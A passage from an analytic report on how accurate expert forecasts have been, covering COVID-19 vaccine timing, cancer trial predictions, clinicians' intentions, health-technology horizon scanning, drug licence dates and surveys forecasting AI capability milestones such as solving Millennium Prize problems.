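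The experts also misjudged which vaccines would do best. They gave protein vaccines, an established type, a 65% chance of passing a final-stage trial and RNA vaccines 47%. The first two to succeed, from Pfizer and Moderna, were both RNA vaccines. On average, the experts expected a first-generation vaccine to be 61% effective, but Pfizer's was 95% effective in its trial. These two effectiveness figures are not quite comparable, because McDonnell and colleagues meant protection against infection and the trial measured protection against illness.

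The manufacturing forecast was less accurate. The team projected that the world would not have 115 million doses, enough for its health workers, until at least December 2021. Countries had given about that many by early February 2021, although some were Chinese and Russian vaccines and many went to people outside health care.

### The same questions for experts and trained forecasters

McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu's *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* reports four monthly surveys, from June to September 2020, that put the same questions to ten subject experts and eleven trained forecasters. The experts had years of research experience in infectious disease. The forecasters ranked in the top 1% of about 15,000 users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and needed no background in biology. Each person drew a probability curve over the possible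 answers. Part-way through each survey, they saw the group's pooled curve and could revise their own, much as in a Delphi survey.

The table gives the pooled median for both groups together. The ratios assume the middle of the forecast month.

| Forecast made | Event | Median forecast | What happened | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Approval in the US or EU by any route | May 2021 | December 2020 | 0.5 |
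| July 2020 | Same | April 2021 | December 2020 | 0.5 |
| August 2020 | US emergency authorisation | February 2021 | December 2020 | 0.6 |
| September 2020 | Same | January 2021 | December 2020 | 0.7 |
| August 2020 | Full US licence | July 2021 | August 2021 | 1.1 |
| September 2020 | Same | October 2021 | August 2021 | 0.9 |
| July 2020 | Approved vaccine given to more than 100,000 people | September 2021 | December 2020 | 0.4 |

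The forecasts for a full licence, made about a year ahead, were off by less than two months. McAndrew and colleagues could not score them because the FDA had not yet licensed any COVID-19 vaccine when they wrote in 2021. The forecasts for faster routes predicted dates that were too late, but they improved every month. The 80% interval from June ran from November 2020 to August 2022 and included the true date, which the ranges from the Canadian survey did not. Asking for a whole probability curve seems to have captured forecasters' uncertainty better than asking for a soonest date.

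The group's largest error was about delivery. It gave a 10% chance of reaching 100,000 vaccinations by the end of 2020, and the United States alone passed that number within about a week of starting. This comparison treats emergency authorisation as approval. Catheter valves and gene therapies took years to go from approval to wide use, but governments had already bought COVID-19 vaccine doses and planned the clinics.

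Neither the experts nor the trained forecasters were clearly more accurate. Only six of the 26 questions had an answer when McAndrew and colleagues scored them. The experts' pooled forecast was better on three questions, two on the timing of approval and one on when a treatment would be shown to save lives. The trained forecasters' pooled forecast was better on the other three, two on how well vaccines would work and one on how many would be in human trials by August. On a scale where the most accurate forecast ranks 1, the average trained forecaster ranked 0.56 and the average expert 0.48, a gap that chance could easily produce. Pooling all 21 people's forecasts gave an average rank of 0.58 and protected against bad individual forecasts, though the pooled forecast was not the most accurate on any question.

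The experts' advantage on dates is suggestive, but it rests on three questions, one of which produced an odd result. The pooled median forecast for when a treatment would be proven to improve survival was March 2021. But researchers in Oxford announced on 16 June 2020, the day after the survey opened, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, and they published the result on 17 July. Some respondents must have missed the news or thought the question meant a new drug.

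In a British study described in *Chimeric forecasting*, experts predicted COVID-19 infections and deaths more accurately than laypeople did, and gave better calibrated ranges. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, found that pooled human forecasts often beat computational models. Neither result bears directly on the timing of a new technology.

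### A bad forecast or an unusual event

Past vaccines gave little reason to expect a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. McDonnell and colleagues' historical figures for a simple vaccine add up to more than nine years before regulatory review. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* reports a New York Times estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine might arrive in 2036 if it went through the usual steps. Regulators approved the first ones within 326 days of the sequencing of the virus's genome, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*. A forecast from a simple base rate would therefore have been far less accurate than any of the experts' forecasts, which were already about nine-tenths shorter than the usual wait.

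Forecasters overestimated how long COVID-19 vaccines would take. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that their forecasters relied on records of vaccines that had gone through the standard process. That process is slow partly because companies take its steps one at a time. They build factories only after a trial succeeds, since most candidates fail. In 2020 governments placed large advance orders and paid for much of the development, so companies could overlap the stages of testing and make doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Decades of earlier research on RNA vaccines also helped, as *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* points out, and so did work on related coronaviruses.

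Almost all of this was public by late June 2020, so the forecasters could have taken it into account. The autumn surge in infections and the vaccines' high efficacy were harder to foresee. The surge sped up the trials, which could report once enough participants had fallen ill, and the vaccines worked so much better than expected that the early results were unmistakable.

Some experts may also have made a mistake about probability. The first vaccine approved is the fastest of many candidates, so it usually arrives sooner than a typical candidate would. If five vaccines each have an independent 20% chance of approval by December, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real candidates are not independent, which lowers the figure, but someone who considers only one vaccine will still predict too late a date. The simulation avoided this mistake by counting all the candidates,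 and its error came from the time estimates.

The June surveys probably gave reasonable forecasts with ranges that were too narrow. A best guess that misses by four or five months is a small error by the standards of medical forecasting, and the actual outcome was near the fast end of what anyone could have justified. The 1.7% in October is harder to defend, since the leading trial was by then well under way. All three exercises forecast essentially the same event, so the fact that they were all too late is evidence from only one case. American officials who spoke of early 2021 came closer than the surveyed experts, although they had political reasons for optimism. The experts in Japan's 1992 survey who forecast an HIV vaccine by 2003 were too optimistic, and that vaccine still doesn't exist.

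### What oncologists expect from cancer trials

Clinical trials provide many more outcomes for testing forecasts than vaccine races do. Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill University and the senior researcher on the Canadian vaccine survey, has spent years comparing doctors' forecasts with trial results. He told The ASCO Post, in *Ethical considerations before launching a clinical cancer trial*, that choosing which treatments to test takes a great deal of expert judgement and that there are not enough patients to test everything. If experts can predict results, funders should listen to them when choosing.

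In one of his group's tests, 137 specialists in lung, bowel and urological cancers each forecast whether five trials in their own field would meet their main goal. On average they gave a 34% chance, close to the 40% of trials that succeeded. But they could not tell which trials would succeed. Their AUC, the measure described earlier for diagnostic software, was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Pooling their answers improved the score to 0.25, and a rule based on past success rates scored 0.19.

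The 40% success rate was typical. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* reports that 118 of 297 trials designed to show that one treatment was better than another succeeded, which is also 40%. At that rate, a forecast that gives every trial the same probability can't score better than 0.24. The rule that scored 0.19 therefore presumably gave different probabilities to different kinds of trial, which most specialists could have done themselves.

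Experts did better in a larger test. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of the specialists first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. The training made no clear difference, with Brier scores of 0.21 for the trained group and 0.22 for the untrained group. Both groups did better than forecasting 50% every time and could partly tell successes from failures, with AUCs of 0.73 for the trained group and 0.70 for the untrained group.

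The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Both covered few trials, which limits the evidence however many experts take part. Trials are also a hard test of forecasting skill. Doctors should randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better, so a treatment that every specialist expected to work would rarely reach a randomised trial, and even good judges will score near 0.25. If 40% of the 25 trials succeeded, the specialists did roughly 10% better than forecasting 40% every time would have.

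Neurologists did no better than the first group of oncologists. Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked 71 of them to predict patients' outcomes in three trials. Their pooled forecasts were about as accurate as a noncommittal rule in the multiple sclerosis and motor neurone disease trials, and much less accurate in the stroke trial. Only 44% of the experts gave 95% ranges that contained the results. Doctors helping to run the trials did no better than outsiders.

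Detailed knowledge of a topic may even make forecasts less accurate. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Kimmelman's group asked cancer researchers whether published mouse experiments would give the same result when other laboratories repeated them. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance of a statistically significant result, but none of the five repeats with results achieved one. Researchers with stronger publication records were more accurate, but those who knew the specific topic best were less accurate. Tichy similarly found optimism among self-rated experts.

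### Investigators' forecasts for their own trials

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues invited 4,443 doctors in charge of new trials, in cancer and many other fields, to make forecasts about their own projects, and 740 answered. Each gave the probabilities that the trial would meet its main goal, recruit its planned number of patients and finish by its planned date. The number of trials differs between rows because results became available at different times.

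| Event | Trials | Average forecast | Actually happened | Investigators' Brier score | Always 50% | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets its main goal | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recruits enough patients | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Finishes on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The investigators overestimated the chances of all three outcomes and were worst at predicting their own schedules. They gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. A forecaster who gave every trial a 27% chance, the share of similar trials that had finished on time, would have scored 0.14 against their 0.52 (lower is better). A trial that closed one day late counted as a failure, so these figures don't show how late the trials were. Only one in six of the invited investigators answered, and optimists may have been more likely to reply.

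The investigators were much better at judging whether the treatment would work. Their AUC for predicting whether a trial would meet its main goal was about 0.76, so those who gave higher probabilities tended to have more successful trials, even though their probabilities were too high. A funder could rank trials by such forecasts, after lowering all of them towards the base rate.

Recruitment was one of the main things that investigators in ordinary trials misjudged, but it was hardly an obstacle for the leading COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer enrolled more than 40,000 people in under four months because the disease was widespread and volunteers were plentiful. Most trials compete for a limited number of eligible patients, so the speed of the 2020 vaccine trials is a poor guide to how long they will take.

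## Clinicians' stated plans and official horizon scanning

The doctors who misjudged when their trials would finish were depending on patients and hospitals. They have more control over their everyday practice, so their plans for it should be more accurate. Health services also ask for short-range forecasts, usually about products that are a year or two from the market. Both kinds of short-range forecast are somewhat informative, but most predict more change than happens, or predict it too soon.

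### From intention to behaviour

Psychologists measure how well intentions predict behaviour with a correlation, where 0 means that intentions don't help predict behaviour. The square of the correlation is the share of the differences in behaviour that intentions account for. *Assessing mental health clinicians' intentions to adopt evidence-based treatments* cites an analysis of 422 studies with an average correlation of 0.53, so intentions accounted for 28% of the differences.

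Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues (2006), in *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, looked for the same link among health professionals. They found ten studies that asked clinicians what they intended to do and then measured what they did. The studies approached 3,777 people and got usable data on 1,623 (43%). Six studies were of nurses, three of doctors and one of pharmacists. The behaviours studied were hand washing and other infection control, teaching patients, keeping records, choosing between drugs and the care that pharmacists provide.

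The results depended on how the researchers measured behaviour. In the five studies where clinicians reported their own behaviour, intentions and related beliefs accounted for 15% to 40% of the differences in behaviour. In the studies that used observers or records, the median correlation was 0.14, equivalent to explaining 2% of the differences. One of the ten studies measured hand washing both ways among 120 American nurses. Their intentions correlated at 0.39 with how often they said they washed their hands, but at only 0.09 with how often observers saw them do it.

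People who have told researchers they intend to do something have a reason to report later that they did it, so the self-reported results are probably too high. The other results may be too low. One study checked patients' charts for notes that nurses had taught them, but a busy nurse may teach without writing it down. The three smallest studies had 50 participants or fewer, too few to detect a modest link.

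Eccles and colleagues concluded that intention is a valid stand-in for behaviour when researchers are developing ways to change clinical practice. That may be right for their purpose, since a researcher comparing two training courses only needs to know which one moves clinicians in the right direction. But a forecaster needs to know what clinicians will do, so the median of 0.14 is more relevant.

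A larger review two years later, *Healthcare professionals' intentions and behaviours* (Godin, Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues, 2008), found the same gap. It pooled 15 studies of 2,112 professionals and found that intentions and related beliefs accounted for 31% of the differences in behaviour on average. The figure was 44% when clinicians reported their own behaviour and 13% when researchers measured it some other way. The average for doctors was 28%, but it falls to about 10% without one study of 765 Californian physicians, who reported for themselves how many patients they had educated.

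Even a high correlation between intentions and behaviour would not be enough for planning. Suppose ten surgeons plan to use a new device in 10% to 100% of their operations, and each ends up using it half as often as planned. The correlation is perfect, because the surgeons who planned to use it most still use it most, but a hospital that ordered devices according to the plans would buy twice as many as it needed. Both reviews measure how well intentions rank clinicians, not how well they predict total use.

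Most of the behaviours in these reviews were also familiar tasks, such as washing hands, that people do partly out of habit. *Transferring social-cognitive theories from individuals to healthcare professionals* argues that theories based on intention suit deliberate choices, such as selecting an antibiotic or offering a vaccine. Adopting a new device is a deliberate choice, so intentions might predict it better than they predict hand washing. But the choice is often someone else's, as it was for many radiologists asked about buying AI and for haematologists whose patients had to agree to gene therapy.

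### Surgeons' forecasts of keyhole surgery

Surgeons' forecasts for keyhole surgery, which is done through small cuts with a camera, are a more direct test because they were about how far a new technique would spread. Bloom (1996), in *Predicting effects of minimal invasive therapy*, surveyed 35 mainly senior academic surgeons in Britain, the United States and Canada, all regarded as leaders in the technique. They named 34 operations that surgeons would do this way within five years and expected 53% of the patients having those operations to get the keyhole version. Two years later, many of the trends seemed to be on course.

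They looked much worse after five years. Bloom (2000), in *Surgeon predictions on growth of minimal invasive therapy*, found enough data to check 12 of the 34 operations, all among the most common. For ten of them, the share done by keyhole surgery in 1997 was 40% to 60% below the forecast. An operation forecast at 53% would therefore have reached somewhere between 21% and 32%. One operation was about 10% below its forecast, and two were above, one of them by 100%. (These counts add up to 13, so the published summary contains a slip.)

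The surgeons made a large error about how many colleagues would change their methods, but they may have been better at predicting what the technique would do for a patient. They expected the average hospital stay for these operations to fall by 62%. Across all 34 operations it fell from 6.8 days to 5.2, or 24%, and much of that matched a general shortening of hospital stays. But in 1997 keyhole patients stayed 2.5 days, 63% less than the 6.7 days for patients who had open surgery. If the surgeons meant only patients who got the new operation, their forecast was almost exactly right, although surgeons may have chosen healthier patients for it.

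Two years was too soon to check the forecast, because adoption could be rising in nearly every operation, as the surgeons had predicted, and still end up at half the level they forecast.

### Scoring an early-warning system

Horizon scanning is the official monitoring of technologies that a health service expects to meet within a few years. The Netherlands has had such a system since 1988, and in 1999 five other countries, including Britain, were trying to set one up. *‘Early warning systems’ for identifying new healthcare technologies* (Robert, Stevens and Gabbay, 1999) advised on how Britain should run its system. It found five earlier attempts to identify new technologies by formal methods. All five had consulted experts, and none had tested whether its method worked.

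They also described a trade-off that any such system faces. Manufacturers and inventors can give the earliest warning, but their information is a poor guide to whether hospitals will adopt a product. Specialists, journals and other countries' agencies can better judge its likely effect, but sometimes only after it is in use. To predict when a technology would become widespread, Robert and colleagues recommended "watchful waiting" with the help of experts, which means checking repeatedly instead of naming a date.

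England's National Horizon Scanning Centre became the first of these systems to have its predictions scored. Simpson and colleagues did this in 2004 by treating the centre as if it were a medical test. The centre had predicted which technologies would have a significant impact on the health service, and three to five years later experts gave their opinion of the impact each one had actually had. Four percentages summarise the result:

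- sensitivity, the share of important technologies that got a warning, was 71%
- specificity, the share of unimportant technologies that got the all-clear, was 73%
- positive predictive value, the share of warnings that were right, was 14%
- negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that were right, was 98%

These figures fit together only if about 6% of the technologies turned out to be important. For 100 technologies, rounded to whole numbers, that gives:

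| | Important | Not important | Total | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre gave a warning | 4 | 25 | 29 | 14% |
| Centre gave the all-clear | 2 | 69 | 71 | 97% |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 | |

Most warnings were wrong because there were so many unimportant technologies. The centre wrongly warned about only 27% of them, but 27% of 94 is 25, while 71% of 6 is only 4. (The all-clears come out at 97% instead of 98% because of the rounding.)

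The 98% is less impressive given that someone who gave every technology the all-clear would have been right 94% of the time. The centre's all-clear lowered the chance that a technology would matter from 6% to between 2% and 3%, and its warning raised that chance to 14%. Whether that is good enough depends on what people do with a warning. If they do a short review, examining 29 technologies to catch four of the six that matter is worthwhile. A hospital that trained staff and built a unit after every warning would waste most of the money.

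Because few of the technologies were important, the sensitivity estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 36% to 92%, so the centre could have been missing most of the important technologies or hardly any.

The experts' later opinions are also an imperfect standard. If the experts overlooked the impact of five technologies that the table counts as false alarms, the share of correct warnings would be 31% rather than 14%. They could also have made the opposite error, because specialists who share a view of what matters may confirm the centre's predictions without looking closely at how much hospitals used the technology.

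A warning can also prevent the impact it predicts. The centre warned about new technologies so that the health service could assess them and, if necessary, control their use. If the health service responded to a warning about an expensive drug by restricting it to a few patients, the experts would later report little impact and the warning would count as false. To tell such cases from bad forecasts, a scorer would need to know which warnings led to action, or compare uptake in countries that received no warning.

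Danish cancer specialists missed 37% of the important new drugs in one study but appear to have raised no false alarms. Douw and Vondeling (2007), in *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation*, asked six oncologists about 19 drugs. The published percentages imply that eight of the drugs were important and that the oncologists picked five of those and no others. Three of the 14 drugs they didn't pick were therefore important.

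Much of the contrast with England comes from a difference in how common important technologies were. The last column of the table below applies the English centre's sensitivity and specificity to the Danish drugs.

| | English centre | Danish oncologists | English centre, if 8 in 19 mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that mattered | 6% | 42% | 42% |
| Warnings that were right | 14% | 100% | 66% |
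| All-clears that were right | 98% | 79% | 78% |

If important technologies had been as common on the English centre's list as on the Danish one, its predictions that a technology would be unimportant would have been almost exactly as reliable as the oncologists'. Its predictions that a technology would be important would still have been less reliable, but the oncologists made only five of these, too few to show that they were better judges. A predictive value from one list is therefore a poor guide to another unless important technologies are about equally common in both.

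Other agencies have checked themselves less strictly. An Austrian programme that scans for new cancer drugs surveyed its users and counted downloads, according to *Looking back on 5 years of horizon scanning in oncology* (2016). The users were satisfied with the timing, choice of topics and depth of information, but they couldn't know from the programme's reports which drugs it had missed.

The American assessment by Lerner and colleagues, which found 15 of 20 predictions right, was also a self-assessment. The predictions came from the ECRI Institute, a non-profit organisation run by Jeffrey Lerner that forecasts the effects of new medical technologies. According to ECRI Institute (2015), the researchers compared forecasts published between 2007 and 2010 with the institute's updated forecasts from 2013 and 2014, and counted a prediction as accurate if the newer forecast agreed with it. The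 two could have agreed because the institute had kept the same assumptions, and some of the updated forecasts may turn out to be wrong.

The choice of technologies also made the task easier. All four (catheter heart valves, robot-assisted surgery, three-dimensional mammography and a compact machine for treating cancer with proton beams) had reached patients by the time of the comparison. The comparison left out ECRI Institute's forecasts for technologies that failed along the way. All five errors were about two of the technologies, so the result is closer to two good cases and two mixed ones than to 20 separate tests. The institute's advice to revise forecasts often is sensible, though a revised forecast would be easier to get right anyway because it is made closer to the event.

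### Companies' forecasts of their own licences

Horizon scanners depend heavily on manufacturers for dates. In 2012, Packer and colleagues reviewed the English centre's first ten years. By then it was concentrating on technologies likely to matter within two or three years and contacting drug companies extensively. The centre tried to report on new drugs about 20 months before launch, so that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had time to assess them, but its timing depended on the accuracy of the companies' dates.

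Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, checked those dates for 123 drugs that European regulators licensed between 2009 and 2013. The companies had told the centre in confidence when they expected to apply for a licence, to get it, or both. Counting a date as accurate if it was no more than one month out, 44% of the application dates were accurate but only 24% of the licence dates. Companies gave both dates for 80 drugs and got both right for nine.

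Companies control when they apply for a licence, but the regulator decides when to grant it and can ask for more information first. Most of the wrong forecasts of licence dates were too early, and new drugs in that group were licensed an average of about ten months later than predicted. When the forecast was too late, new drugs were licensed an average of about five months earlier than predicted.

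The study covered only licensed drugs, which makes the companies' forecasts look better than they were. It could not include the dates companies had given for drugs that regulators rejected or that failed in trials. The centre also had no company date for 71 of the 194 drugs and new uses licensed in the period.

The summary of the paper gives almost two-thirds as the share of short-term predictions that were accurate, but the detailed results don't support that. Almost two-thirds of the accurate predictions were short-term, which is a different thing:

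| Time from forecast to licence | Licence forecasts | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two years | 63 | 17 | 27% |
| More than two years | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| All | 108 | 26 | 24% |

So nearly three in four company forecasts made within two years of the licence were wrong by more than a month. A planner relying on the summary alone would trust these dates far too much.

### What separated the better forecasts

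Forecasters usually assume that near dates are easier to predict, and the gap between 27% and 20% fits that assumption. But the gap is small, and the sorting method probably exaggerates it. Doos and colleagues measured the lead time back from the actual licence date, so a company that expected a licence in 18 months and got it after 30 counts as having forecast more than two years ahead. Delays therefore push wrong forecasts into the long-range group. Sorting by the wait the company expected would avoid this.

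Near-term forecasts have a clearer advantage in the size of their errors. An error of ten months makes it harder for a health service to prepare a budget, but earlier surveys missed artificial hearts by decades. Horizon scanners ask about a product only once a company is well into testing it, when many of the reasons for a long delay have gone. The surgeons' five-year forecasts were about a technique that already existed, but they were still wrong by about half because the number of surgeons who would change their practice was unknown.

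Clinicians' stated intentions seem to predict their behaviour better when the question is precise. Godin and colleagues sorted the studies they reviewed by whether the question about intention matched the behaviour later measured, in the action, the kind of patient and the setting. Intentions and related beliefs accounted for 39% of the differences in behaviour when the two matched and 10% when they didn't. In one mismatched study, nurses said how they intended to support women in labour, and the researcher then measured how long the labours lasted. Part of the gap arises because the well-matched studies also tended to rely on clinicians' own reports of what they did.

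Two other results suggest that precision itself matters. *What are health professionals' intentions toward using research and products of research*, a later review, reports correlations of 0.47 to 0.69 between nurses' intentions and their use of gloves or hand hygiene, but only 0.13 for following guidelines in general. In an early American study, researchers described a specific patient to 93 doctors before asking which drug they would choose. The doctors' answers accounted for up to 27% of the variation in their later recorded prescriptions, about twice the average for independently checked behaviour. A survey could likewise describe a device, its price and a patient before asking clinicians whether they would use the device.

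Many of the long-range forecasts failed because it was unclear whether the product would work. Forecasts for a known product avoid that problem, but they can still be wrong about how much people will use it. Dutch officials estimate what a new cancer drug will cost before deciding whether to pay for it, when the drug and its approved use are already known. *Affordability of oncology drugs* (Geenen, Jut and colleagues, 2020) compared such estimates with actual spending. The estimates totaled €141 million, and the country spent €82 million. This 72% overestimate isn't necessarily an error about uptake, because the totals don't show whether fewer patients received the drugs or hospitals paid less for them.

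## The record of surveys on AI capabilities

AI surveys resemble the old medical forecasts more than the Dutch drug estimates, because most of their questions concern the date of something nobody yet knows how to build. The best-known ones began in the 2010s, so many of their nearer dates have passed. Respondents' dates were too early for robots, somewhat too late for language software, and decades too late for mathematics.

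### Who answered

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints their questionnaire, which asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040.

The result depended on who replied. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Their response rate was 64%, compared with 31% overall, and they typically gave earlier dates. Only 29 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

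AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, avoided this problem by writing to everyone in a defined group, or to a random half of it. Its 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to people who had published at two leading conferences on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which widened the list to six conferences and journals and offered each respondent $50.

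| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Machines can do every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Machines can do every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every job, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Machines can do every job, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

A 15% response rate is low, though far higher than the 2% or 3% in the European radiology surveys. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers in industry and those with many citations were less likely to answer, but neither trait made much difference to the dates people gave. Place of study mattered more, as respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others.

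Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The organisers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and published the year in which the average crossed 50%. The Japanese surveys instead published the median of the individual dates. Respondents who think an event may never happen lower the average curve, which makes the published date later.

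### Every task and every job

In all three surveys, the first milestone was the point at which unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second was the point at which they could do the same for every occupation. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the two forecast dates should be close together. They were 104 years apart in the 2022 survey and 69 years apart in the 2023 survey.

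The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of the two questions, so a difference in expertise can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Respondents to the second question had first considered particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought difficulties to mind. Some may have taken "occupation" to include physical work and "task" to exclude it, or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

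The forecasts also depended on the answer format. Half of the respondents gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each of three fixed years. The first format produced a forecast of 17 years until machines can do every task, and the second produced 34 years. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the results of the two formats, and neither format has a track record that would justify preferring it.

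These effects are larger than most of the changes between surveys, but they don't account for those changes, since AI Impacts kept its wording nearly constant. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then 24, while Japan's forecasts for preventing metastasis stayed about 15 years away.

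### Milestones already reached

The AI Impacts surveys also covered narrower tasks, which are easier to score. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. The 2016 survey included 32 tasks. The 2023 survey included 39, with about 250 people answering on each.

The table also includes a forecast from a 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters" when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics.

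| Milestone | Who forecast it | Median | Reached | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Researchers, 2016 | 2020 | July 2019 | 0.9 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Researchers, 2016 | 2024 | About 2023 | 0.8 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | Researchers, 2016 | 2026 | Late 2022 | 0.7 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | Researchers, 2016 | 2024 | August 2021 | 0.6 |
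| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Researchers, 2016 | 2050 | November 2025 | 0.3 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | AI specialists, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 | 0.4 |
| Same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 | 0.2 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | Researchers, 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 0.1 |

Some of these dates are approximate, but a year's difference wouldn't change the pattern. The essay date is the release of ChatGPT, and the poker date is when a program beat professionals at six-player games, though it never entered the World Series. The forecasts for language and programming were a few years too late, a modest error by medical standards. Competition mathematics took a fifth to two-fifths of the expected time.

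The last row shows the largest error in either direction among the AI forecasts. The survey asked when AI would solve a problem from a list of famous unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal AI system and includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

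The actual event was close to the survey's wording. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had the system work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company.

A strict scorer could still dispute whether the AI met the condition "without more input". The title of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI, but the summary credits OpenAI's mathematicians. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of commercial AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before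 its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, is more famous but fits the criterion less well, because the proof is by a person and a machine. Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he had found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The Lean community checked the proof and announced its "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The September result is therefore the better one to score, though using the November one would leave the ratio at 0.1.

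The survey's definition of feasibility makes the forecast look slightly worse still. If a laboratory solved the problem in September 2026, solving it could arguably have been "feasible" up to a year earlier.

If the respondents thought this had the same chance of happening each year, with even odds by 2050, then they gave it a 7% chance of happening within the first three years. One such event doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated, but the Putnam and Olympiad forecasts were wrong in the same direction. The three successes are related, so they amount to less than three independent tests, yet the different groups of forecasters all expected AI to succeed at mathematics later than it did.

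Forecasts made closer to the event were little better. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 people. That question requires an AI to work independently and a paper to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so its date will be later than September 2026 even if the same proof settles it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. He also reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

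A failed attempt gave little warning of the proof either. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. The model failed, though it made a large advance on a related question. The proof came three months later.

### Late, disputed and still to come

A table that includes only milestones already reached will make forecasters look too cautious, for the same reason that Japan's long-dated topics did. The next table covers milestones that have not yet been reached.

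| Milestone | Survey | Median | Position | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | People were still winning when the date passed | Above 1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by the end of 2025 | At least 1.7 |
| Build any Lego set with a general-purpose robot | 2016 | 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 | At least 1.1 |
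| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Disputed | 0.6, or above 1 |
| Research and write a paper for a leading machine learning conference | 2023 | 2042 | Disputed | Perhaps 0.1 |
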